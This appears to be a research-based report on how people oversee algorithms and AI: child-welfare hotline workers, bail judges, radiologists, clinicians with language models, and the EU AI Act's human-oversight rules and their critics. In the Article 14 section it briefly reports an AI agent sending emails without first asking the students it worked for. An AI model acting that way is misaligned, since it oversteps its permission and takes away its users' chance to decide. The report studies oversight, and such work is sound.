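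After the launch, the county discovered that the program had been miscalculating some scores because database queries had wrongly returned zeros, as if a family had no history with the county. Deliberately showing workers false scores would be unethical, so the fault gave researchers a rare chance to see how workers respond to errors in real cases. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out which scores the program should have displayed and compared them with what the workers saw and did. Their data covered 11,802 cases from before and after the launch, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate.

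The workers used the score but didn't follow it blindly. They investigated about 45 percent of cases both before and after the launch, but the share rose from 58 to 71 percent among cases that deserved the mandatory label. They investigated only 66 percent of all the cases that the program labeled mandatory, and 57 percent of those it labeled mandatory by mistake.

Workers corrected for errors better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. They were about equally likely to investigate a case that deserved the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even if the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. When the score was too high, workers noticeably corrected for it only in the highest range.

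Workers may have found it easier to correct low scores because they fear missing an abused child more than making a needless visit. But professionals don't always err on the side of caution. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which Maryland judges tended to follow sentencing recommendations for violent offenders that were mistakenly low and to discount those that were mistakenly high.

### What the hotline workers could see

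The workers had heard the call, which was not part of the program's input. They could also look up the correct information in the county's records when the program had used a mistaken zero. They had learned the job before the score existed, so they knew how to judge a case from the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after the score was introduced would do as well.

Workers could correct for the fault without noticing it. If a caller describes a toddler alone in a flat and the records show two earlier removals, a worker who relies heavily on these facts will send an investigator whether the score is 6 or 19. The study therefore shows that workers used other information well, but not that they could tell when the program had failed.

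The study also treats the recalculated score as correct, although it is only a prediction. Some recalculated scores differed because the facts of the case had changed since the call, such as when the county had identified someone else as the perpetrator. Investigators' findings are better evidence. Among investigated families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low and for 15 percent of the others. The workers' extra investigations seem to have reached families who needed help. We can't tell how many children the workers missed, because nobody visited the families whose cases they dropped.

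### Bail judges and their algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. These judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at liberty. By law, they may consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime, so researchers can measure how well they decide. An algorithm scores these risks from facts such as age, earlier convictions and current charges, and recommends release or detention. The judges overruled 12 percent of its release recommendations and 54 percent of its detention recommendations.

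Judges may overrule the algorithm because they are strict or lenient, which has nothing to do with accuracy. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, they ask whether those 80 get into less trouble than the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

The judge will have detained some of those 80 low-scoring defendants, and nobody knows whether they would have missed court if released. If judges are good at spotting and detaining the ones who would miss court, evaluating the algorithm only on the low-scoring defendants they released will make it look better than it is.

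The researchers got around this by using the court's schedule, which in effect assigns defendants to judges at random within each shift. Every judge therefore sees a similar mix of people, but some judges release far more of them than others. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, 12 percent of those released get into trouble when judges release 80 percent, and 13 percent do when judges release 90 percent. Extending that trend to judges who release everyone gives an estimate of 14 percent for the whole group, including those who went to jail. The researchers repeated this for a range of scores to estimate how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate.

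This assumes that the line continues as expected, but the researchers usually had to extend it only a short way, because some judges released nearly every low-scoring defendant. When they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated best and worst cases for the remaining defendants, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

The main estimate is that 90 percent of the judges did worse and 10 percent did better. These shares are corrected for chance, because most judges' individual records are too noisy to show for certain whether they did better or worse. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although this estimate is less precise, with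 a standard error of 14 points.

The judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released got into trouble. If the judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7 percent of all defendants would have got into trouble. These figures imply a rate of about 9 percent among the detained defendants, so the judges may have detained safer people than they released. However, the margin of error is wide enough that the two groups could have been equally risky.

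When Angelova and colleagues weighted each offense by its harm to society, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The weighting matters because a judge might reasonably accept more missed court dates to prevent one assault. The judges did worse even though the algorithm only adds up points, and a more sophisticated program that used the same facts outperformed 95 percent of them.

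These judges didn't necessarily undervalue the algorithm. A judge may think it is generally accurate and still often believe that the defendant in front of her is an exception.

### Private information that helps and private information that misleads

To find out what the better judges did differently, the researchers sorted the judges into two groups by likely performance. Both groups overruled the algorithm about equally often and responded in much the same way to the facts about defendants that it used. The difference in performance seems to come from private information, which the judges had and the algorithm did not.

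Judges there usually decide from a written report before a hearing that lasts less than five minutes. Besides the scores, the report includes information the algorithm ignores, such as whether the defendant has a telephone or is considered a threat to the community by a court officer. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted much. They were also more likely to release people with aggravating factors such as a perceived threat to others, which did predict trouble. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones gave more to mental health, substance abuse and money.

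Weaker judges also seem to have reacted to events unrelated to the defendant before them. In the four shifts after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower. The better judges' release rate didn't change significantly after such cases.

Neither experience nor a law degree predicted which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Angelova and colleagues suggest that police work may train people to decide fast without considering alternatives, though they don't claim to have explained the difference.

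### Following the algorithm to avoid blame

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for reelection, who have more to lose, became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterward, and the rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

This does not necessarily contradict the idea that people turn away from machines as the stakes rise, because only the judges' personal stakes rose. A mistake would have done the public the same harm in any month. Detention is also the politically safer choice, since voters are more likely to hear about a released defendant who kills someone than about a harmless one who sits in jail. These judges may have been looking for a reason to be strict rather than trusting the algorithm more.

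A recommendation can protect a lenient judge too. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. If a released defendant commits a crime, for instance, the judge can point out that the algorithm recommended releasing him. This reasoning is similar to that of the Americans who judged a doctor less harshly for a harmful dose when an AI had recommended it.

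### How radiologists lose the benefit of a good prediction

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists sometimes saw only the X-ray and sometimes also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. For each possible abnormality, they estimated the probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared the answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test.

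The AI, which saw only the X-ray, agreed with the specialists more closely than 78 percent of the radiologists did. Yet the radiologists did no better on average when they had its predictions. Having the clinical history brought their estimates 4 percent closer to the specialists' view.

The radiologists took the AI's predictions into account, moving their estimates 18 percent closer to the AI's. In a survey at the end, only 16 percent of them considered it inaccurate. But they made mistakes in combining its predictions with what they had seen themselves.

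Agarwal and colleagues describe this with a formula about odds. A probability of 20 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A radiologist's final estimate is

log(final odds) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(odds from her own reading)

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if they didn't. Someone who combines this evidence perfectly with their own reading gives the AI's evidence (*b*) and their own reading (*d*) a weight of 1 each. In the best-fitting model, *d* is 0.88 and *b* is only 0.26, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own reading.

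Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20 percent, and the AI then provides independent evidence that should multiply her odds by 10. Her odds should rise from 0.25 to 2.5, a probability of 71 percent. If she gives the evidence a weight of 0.26 and her own reading full weight, she multiplies her odds by only 1.8 and ends up at 31 percent. The radiologists' decisions imply that they typically consider a false alarm half as bad as a missed finding, which makes follow-up worthwhile above 33 percent. She therefore sends the patient home, as she would have without the AI, even though its evidence justified follow-up.

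Giving the AI's prediction too little weight can waste a correct prediction, but it can't make a radiologist's decisions worse than they would have been without the AI, because she still moves in the right direction. Over many patients, she should gain something. The radiologists gained nothing on average, which the researchers explain by saying that they also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came largely from the same X-ray.

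Suppose 10 percent of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 20 percent, while the AI's estimate is 40 percent. The AI is responding to the same shadow, which she has already taken into account, so if it usually gives 60 percent or more when such a shadow is dangerous, 40 percent is a reason to lower her estimate. Instead, she compares 40 percent with the usual 10 percent, treats it as evidence of disease, and, even with a weight of 0.26, raises her estimate to 28 percent.

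The researchers sorted the readings by how this mistake should affect radiologists' estimates. In 25 percent of readings, treating the AI as independent should still move radiologists in the right direction and not too far, and seeing its prediction brought their estimates 9.5 percentage points closer to the specialists' verdict. In 22 percent, it should move them in the wrong direction, and their estimates ended up 4.2 points further off. In the other 52 percent, it should move them in the right direction but perhaps too far, and their estimates ended up 3.2 points further off. Across all readings, the gains and losses nearly cancel out. The AI's predictions helped when they gave a condition a very low probability and did harm when they were uncertain.

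The radiologists therefore relied on the AI too little in some cases and too much in others, and their average trust would hide both errors. Other doctors had already treated these patients, so the radiologists' mistakes couldn't hurt them. Even so, the radiologists were as accurate as those who had first read the X-rays. The AI was an image classifier from 2019. Agarwal and colleagues caution that people may combine their knowledge differently with generative AI, which can explain its output and answer questions.

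### Clinicians who use language models

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes three of the randomized trials that have since tested doctors with language models. Goh and colleagues found in 2024 that doctors with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, even though GPT-4 did well by itself. In 2025 they found that GPT-4 helped doctors make better decisions about patient care, but the doctors took longer and did not reliably beat GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed better with an AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, but again did not reliably beat the AI alone.

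If a doctor and a model together do no better than the model alone, the doctor's overrides do about as much harm as good. Her overrides could be more useful at the bedside than in a trial where she and the model work from the same written case, because at the bedside she can see that a patient is sweating or hear that he has stopped taking his pills.

Other studies find that professionals defer too much to AI. In an experiment also described in *AI Consilium*, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians recommendations from a deliberately biased AI. The clinicians became less accurate, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning didn't solve the problem. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made doctors agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained significant errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026)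 also found false reliance, alongside improved accuracy. Professionals outside medicine can be just as deferential, like the data scientists and designers who failed to notice the flaw in a coding agent's analysis.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) counted how often pathology experts corrected a mistake or abandoned a right answer after seeing an estimate from an AI, which was not described as a language model. The experts judged whether tumor cells made up more than 25 percent of a tissue sample, first alone and then with the AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. Of those switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, a net loss of nine correct answers.

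The experts made harmful switches in 38 of 560 cases, or 7 percent. Like the trivia tournament's figures, this rate probably overstates how discerning the experts were, because the 560 cases include all those in which the AI was right. The share of wrong advice they accepted must be higher. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

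De-Arteaga and colleagues noticed a similar divide in 2020. Researchers had mostly found excessive deference in diagnostic tasks, where someone could in principle discover the answer, and algorithm aversion in predictions of what people will do, which are never certain. This pattern resembles the claim that people trust machines more on objective tasks. The doctors and judges broadly fit the pattern, but the radiologists fit it less well because they gave too little weight to a machine's diagnosis. Nobody gave the same professionals both kinds of task, so the pattern may reflect differences between the professions or the machines.

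### When an override is likely to help

A professional's private information is a good reason to overrule a machine only if it predicts the outcome and the machine hasn't already used it. What a caller tells a hotline worker meets both conditions. A defendant's lack of a telephone doesn't predict the outcome, and a shadow on a scan that the AI has also detected is already part of its assessment. People can easily mistake either for special insight, since noticing a useless detail feels the same as noticing a useful one.

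People in other professions also tend to overrate the exceptions they make. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which hiring managers who often overruled an algorithm ended up with worse employees, and another in which doctors departed from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat, mostly without a good medical reason. But in a third study they cite, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients did, perhaps because the doctors knew more.

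Knowing where a machine is weak also helps. A hotline worker who knows that the program sometimes misses a family's history can check the records and, if she finds an earlier removal, conclude that the true risk is higher than the score. The program displayed only a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that adding the facts behind it might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from opening the records. But knowing about a weakness isn't always enough. The radiologists knew that the AI lacked the clinical history, and they still combined its predictions badly with their own.

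Feedback could teach people when they are right to overrule an algorithm, but professionals in these jobs get little of it. A judge never finds out what a detained defendant would have done. When a released defendant commits a violent crime, the case usually goes to a different judge, so the one who released him doesn't learn from it. This may be why experience didn't make the judges better, whereas the trivia players, who learned the answer within seconds, improved during a single tournament. None of the three main studies varied feedback, so we can only guess at its effect on professionals. A court could test it by sending half of its judges regular reports that compare the behavior of the defendants they released with that of the defendants the algorithm would have released, then checking whether those judges' overrides improved.

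Until people get better at judging when to overrule a machine, an employer could limit when they see its prediction or when they can overrule it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether a radiologist, the AI, or both should read each X-ray for one common abnormality, given how radiologists actually behave. If a missed diagnosis is harmful enough, radiologists should read about half of the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction, and the AI should decide the rest alone. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own reading, far more patients would benefit from having both.

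Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single rule for bail decisions suits every judge. Requiring all judges to follow the algorithm would prevent the mistakes of the 90 percent who override it badly, but would also lose the good judgment of the 10 percent who override it well. Allowing only judges with a good record to override it would be better in principle. But most judges' records are too noisy to identify the good ones reliably, and a judge who had to follow the algorithm could not show that she had improved.

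## European law on human oversight and what the findings mean for it

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will soon require that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to reject its output. They will also have to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on such output too much. The article doesn't mention the opposite mistake of relying on it too little, which many of the radiologists and bail judges made.

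### What overseers must be able to do

A system generally counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, is such a product itself, or is used in sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal justice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites an official estimate that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

Suppose a university uses such a system to score applicants. Under the current text, published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system's supplier must enable the university's overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

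- understand what the system can and can't do, such as that it misreads foreign school certificates, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, so that nobody takes a score of 70 for a 70 percent chance of graduating
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- interrupt the system safely, with a stop button or something similar

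A stop button can't undo what an agent has already done. In a 2026 study, for example, an agent sent emails without first asking the students it worked for. The power to reject an agent's output is therefore useful only if the agent waits for a person's decision before acting.

The rules are stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police and border authorities can be exempt if this requirement counts as disproportionate under EU or national law.

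Article 14 applies to the supplier, which the Act calls the provider. Another article requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division doesn't match the causes of automation bias. A provider can improve the screen that an admissions officer looks at, but only the university can stop giving her 200 applications a day. They think deployers plausibly have a duty to address the causes under their control, though the Act doesn't say so explicitly.

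### When the rules apply

None of these duties applies yet. The rules for sensitive uses, such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. A few days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union said it postponed the rules because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready.

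The rules will apply to systems already in use before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. A bank could therefore use an older credit-scoring system unchanged for years without having to meet Article 14. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies no longer have to ensure that employees who work with AI understand it well enough, but they must take measures to support that understanding. The separate duty to choose competent overseers for high-risk systems remains.

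### A warning about one kind of mistake

The Act names only one psychological bias, automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention any cognitive bias. The Act uses the term to mean overtrust in AI outputs, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also notes.

The 11 professionals who missed the flaw in a coding agent's analysis show that overseers need this warning. But a warning can also make people reject good output. If it makes an overseer more suspicious of an accurate system but no better at spotting its errors, she will introduce more errors than she corrects.

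Laux and Ruschemeier call this overcorrection. They point out that a provider could have a reason to encourage it, because Article 14 makes the provider responsible for awareness of over-reliance, while rejecting good output harms the deployer and the people affected. They also consider a more favorable reading, in which lawmakers accepted some human error in order to let humans make the decisions. That choice would be defensible, but overseers could still wrongly reject some applicants.

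Article 14 provides some basis for correcting undue distrust of AI, because it requires overseers to understand a system's capacities as well as its limitations. A provider could meet this requirement by showing them where the system does better than people. Technical standards could address distrust explicitly by requiring providers to test whether overseers rely on the system too little as well as too much. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards refer to the latest research on how people interact with AI, which would include research on algorithm aversion.

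### Four combinations of stakes and apparent objectivity

Overseers may make different mistakes depending on the stakes and on how objective the output looks. The table combines results from different experiments, so its entries are hypotheses. Nobody has given the same people all four kinds of output from equally accurate systems.

| Output | Example | Mistake to watch for | Possible safeguard |
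|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes, looks objective | An estimate of a crowd's size | Following a number because a machine produced it | Occasional checks against a real count |
| Low stakes, looks subjective | A draft advertisement | Refusing useful help | Trying it and measuring the results |
| High stakes, looks subjective | An assessment of a criminal case file | Choosing a less accurate human | Comparing the system's record with the human's |
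| High stakes, looks objective | A credit or risk score | Overlooking the judgments behind the number | Reviewing what it predicts and where the cutoff lies |

Misjudging low-stakes AI output usually does little harm, and most of these uses fall outside the high-risk rules. Someone who wrongly trusts a machine's estimate of a crowd may order too much food. Someone who refuses help with a draft also loses little, and the advertising experiment suggests that people may not refuse it very often.

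People have the most reason to feel that a human should decide when a task is serious and seems to call for judgment. More than half of the German students given the criminal case files chose the human, even though they knew the algorithm was more accurate. A warning about automation bias could strengthen this preference. An overseer also needs to know how often people get such cases wrong.

People don't always defer to high-stakes output that looks like calculation. The bail judges rejected more than half of the algorithm's recommendations to detain. But an overseer can reject many individual scores without ever asking what the score predicts or who chose the cutoff, and this risk gets less attention.

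A system might score job applicants by their chance of promotion within five years. If managers used to promote men more readily than equally good women, the system could predict promotions accurately and still repeat the managers' preference for men. An overseer who checks whether high scorers were promoted will find nothing wrong. The error is using promotion as a measure of merit, a choice somebody made before the system made any predictions.

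A cutoff also involves a judgment about which errors matter more. Suppose a bank gains €1,000 when a borrower repays a loan and loses €9,000 when she doesn't. It should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above

cutoff = gain from a repaid loan / (gain from a repaid loan + loss from a default)

which is 1,000 / 10,000, or 10 percent. About nine in ten of the applicants just above this line would have repaid. The formula counts only the bank's money. If a loan is also worth €1,000 to a borrower who repays it, because she can buy a van and take on more work, the gain rises to €2,000 and the cutoff to about 18 percent. An applicant with a 15 percent chance of default gets the loan under one cutoff and not under the other, although her score is the same and nobody has made an error in arithmetic.

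Measuring fairness involves similar choices. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers its selections unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of another's. If the employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, which fails the provider's test. But inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the employer might reasonably see no pattern in such small numbers. EU discrimination law has relied less on statistics like these and more on context, so the provider's test can't settle whether the selections were unfair.

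In its 2026 amendment, the European Union noted that biased risk scores for permits and licenses can keep some groups from using public services. The amendment allows more organizations to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, if they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. These data could show that a cutoff excludes one group more often than another, but somebody still has to decide whether the cutoff is justified.

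An individual overseer is badly placed to decide whether a system's target and cutoff are right. A loan officer who thinks the cutoff should be 18 percent instead of 10 would have to overrule every refusal between the two, and so replace the bank's policy with her own. The people who adopt the system should review its target and cutoff before anyone uses it.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

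The case for moving responsibility away from individual overseers goes beyond cutoffs. Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which was written while the AI Act was still a proposal. He argues that these policies require oversight that people mostly can't provide.

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. An agency can satisfy such a rule by having an employee sign whatever the machine recommends. Another 14 emphasize human discretion, but Green cites evidence that people usually make results worse when they depart from an algorithm's advice. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" oversight, which typically means the overseer understands the system, can disagree with it and considers other information. Green finds little evidence that such oversight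 works either. Explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

Green also sees a contradiction in the overseer's job. An agency often adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to catch its errors, even though judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

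His second objection is that oversight makes bad systems look safe and shifts the blame for them. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but someone else had chosen to give them the tool.

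Green therefore wants government agencies to justify a system before they use it for serious decisions. An agency would have to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works in experiments, first with ordinary people and then with the professionals who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green would let an algorithm that has proved trustworthy make most decisions that need little discretion. People alone would make decisions that need a lot of discretion if the algorithm has not proved trustworthy. In cases between these two, people would decide by default, and an agency would add an algorithm only if research showed that it helped.

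This scheme is based on how much discretion a decision needs, which can differ from how objective its output looks. A credit score seems to involve no discretion, but choosing the cutoff requires it.

Later evidence supports much of Green's argument, since most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overruled. But a few did better, and the trivia players improved on their agents' answers, so good oversight is possible. An agency can't assume its staff will provide it, so Green's demand for a test beforehand is reasonable.

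### Errors that nobody foresaw

Even if most overrides do harm, a good reason to keep the power to overrule is that tests before launch can only cover problems somebody thought to test for. Nobody had planned for the database fault in Allegheny County, and it would have done more damage if the county had forced its hotline workers to follow the score.

The value of the power to overrule depends on how often overseers notice such faults. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a year, and overseers' ordinary overrides add 20 errors. Once every five years, a fault occurs that would cause 500 errors before engineers found it, but only 100 if overseers noticed it. If overseers notice every such fault, the power to overrule prevents an average of 80 errors a year and causes 20. If they notice only one in five, it prevents an average of 16 a year and does more harm than good.

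Green also doesn't want algorithms to run without people. His evidence is mostly about overrides of individual predictions, so it has less bearing on whether people should be able to shut down a system that has clearly gone wrong. An organization could make it easy to report a fault or stop the system but ask for a written reason for reversing a single output. Agencies already use written reasons and supervisor approval for overrides, though Green notes that researchers still need to evaluate these measures.

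Article 14 requires that the people responsible for oversight be able to reject an output in any situation, but it doesn't clearly give that power to everyone who uses the system. A deployer might therefore be allowed to give that power only to people with a good record of overrides, if the deployer could identify them. This is only one possible reading of rules that don't apply yet.

### Letting people adjust a forecast slightly

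Letting people slightly adjust a model's forecasts has some of the best experimental support of any remedy for poorly calibrated trust. In the first study in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 288 people predicted how well high school students had done on a mathematics test. They could use a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32 percent chose the model, compared with 76 percent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

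A second study with 816 people found that the size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected whether people chose the model. Forty-seven percent chose it when they couldn't change its forecasts, 71 percent when they could change them by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68 percent when the limit was 2. People seem to want some control over the forecasts, even if it's too little to change them much.

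In a third study, participants used one method for ten forecasts, learned how they had done, and chose a method for ten more.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model with adjustments of up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model with unlimited adjustments | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts alone | 24.5 |

Participants chose their own method, so the people in each row may differ in skill. But the researchers randomly offered participants either limited or unlimited adjustments, and those offered limited ones made smaller errors on average. The benefit came from getting people to use the model and keeping their forecasts close to its own. Their adjustments often made the model's forecasts worse.

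Letting people adjust forecasts reduces under-reliance on both algorithms and other people. In a further study, it raised the share who chose an algorithm's forecasts from 46 to 69 percent and the share who chose another person's from 21 to 41 percent. But small adjustments offer little protection when the model is badly wrong, because someone who may move a forecast by only 2 percentiles can't correct an error of 40. The researchers say that tight limits may backfire when people know something important that the model doesn't.

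For the same reason, being able to adjust an output slightly can't replace the power to reject it, which Article 14 requires. Small adjustments also work poorly for decisions with a cutoff. If the cutoff is a 10 percent default risk and a loan officer may change the estimate by up to 2 percentage points, the officer can approve an applicant rated at 11 percent but not one rated at 15.

### Showing a record for each kind of task

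A system can have a high overall success rate and still be weak on some kinds of cases. If it gets 891 of 900 routine cases right and 59 of 100 unusual ones, its overall accuracy is 95 percent. An overseer who knows only that figure will probably trust the system too much on the unusual cases and may waste time checking the routine ones. If she knew the separate rates, 99 percent for routine cases and 59 percent for unusual ones, she could focus her checks on the unusual cases.

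The evidence for this remedy is indirect but encouraging. In the 2026 trivia tournament, teams worked out which topics their agents were bad at and muted them more often on those. People in the robot experiment also took control less often after seeing the robot act correctly at critical moments. Neither study gave people a written record for each kind of task, so whether one works as well as experience is worth testing.

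A good track record doesn't always persuade people, as the German students' choices show, and for some subjective tasks there may be no agreed way to compile one.

Some of the necessary figures should exist once the Act's rules apply. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, a provider's technical documentation must include the system's expected overall accuracy and its accuracy for specific groups of people. A deployer could show these figures next to each output, so that an overseer has them when she needs them.

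### Asking for a first judgment

If an overseer has to write down her own answer before seeing the machine's, she can't simply copy it. Green considers this approach promising and cites experiments in which it improved the decisions people made with an algorithm.

Having people judge a case before they see the AI's estimate isn't a complete solution. The pathology experts in the 2026 study first judged each tissue sample alone, and after seeing the AI's estimate they still changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. They might have done even worse without a first judgment, but the study had no comparison group that skipped this step.

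Asking people for a first judgment could also make them use a good system less. In the first study in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, some participants saw the model's forecast before making their own and could use it as they liked. Their forecasts differed from the model's by 8 percentiles on average, compared with 19 for people who didn't see it. Those who saw the forecast were more accurate because the model was better than they were. Nobody in the study made a forecast and then revised it after seeing the model's, so this is only indirect evidence. Asking for a first judgment probably makes most sense where the overseer has information that the system lacks, or where following a wrong answer would be especially harmful.

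Article 14 requires two people to confirm a facial recognition match separately, but not to judge it before they know the system's answer. If each of two officers independently accepts a false match 20 percent of the time, both will accept it only 4 percent of the time. If both start from the same on-screen message that the system has found a match, they may make the same mistake, and the second officer will add much less protection. The danger is real, since Green cites a study in which London police judged matches to be correct at three times the true rate. To make their judgments more independent, each officer could pick the suspect from several similar faces before learning which one the system had chosen.

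### Recording whether overrides were right

An employer can't tell good oversight from bad by counting only how often its staff overrule a system, because an overseer who rejects 20 percent of outputs may be catching errors or creating them. Green warns that some official guidance treats frequent disagreement as a sign of meaningful oversight, which could encourage people to overrule a system just to show they are paying attention.

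The employer should instead record each override and, where possible, its outcome. If half of a person's overrides would be right by luck, a success rate of 60 percent is clearly better than luck only after about 100 overrides with known outcomes. Someone who overrides one case in eight would have to review about 800 cases to reach that number. For many decisions, the outcome never becomes known, such as whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well.

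Employers could get around this by mixing old cases with known outcomes into an overseer's work, including some the system got right and some it got wrong. The results would show whether she relies on the system too much or too little, and she should see them too.

Such records would also help enforce the law. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that a court could usually tell from one decision whether automation bias had influenced it, and they expect courts to depend on expert witnesses. Experts could look at time stamps and might suspect that an officer who approved 40 refusals in two minutes wasn't paying attention. To tell whether a slower colleague who overruled half of the refusals did any better, they would need cases with known answers.
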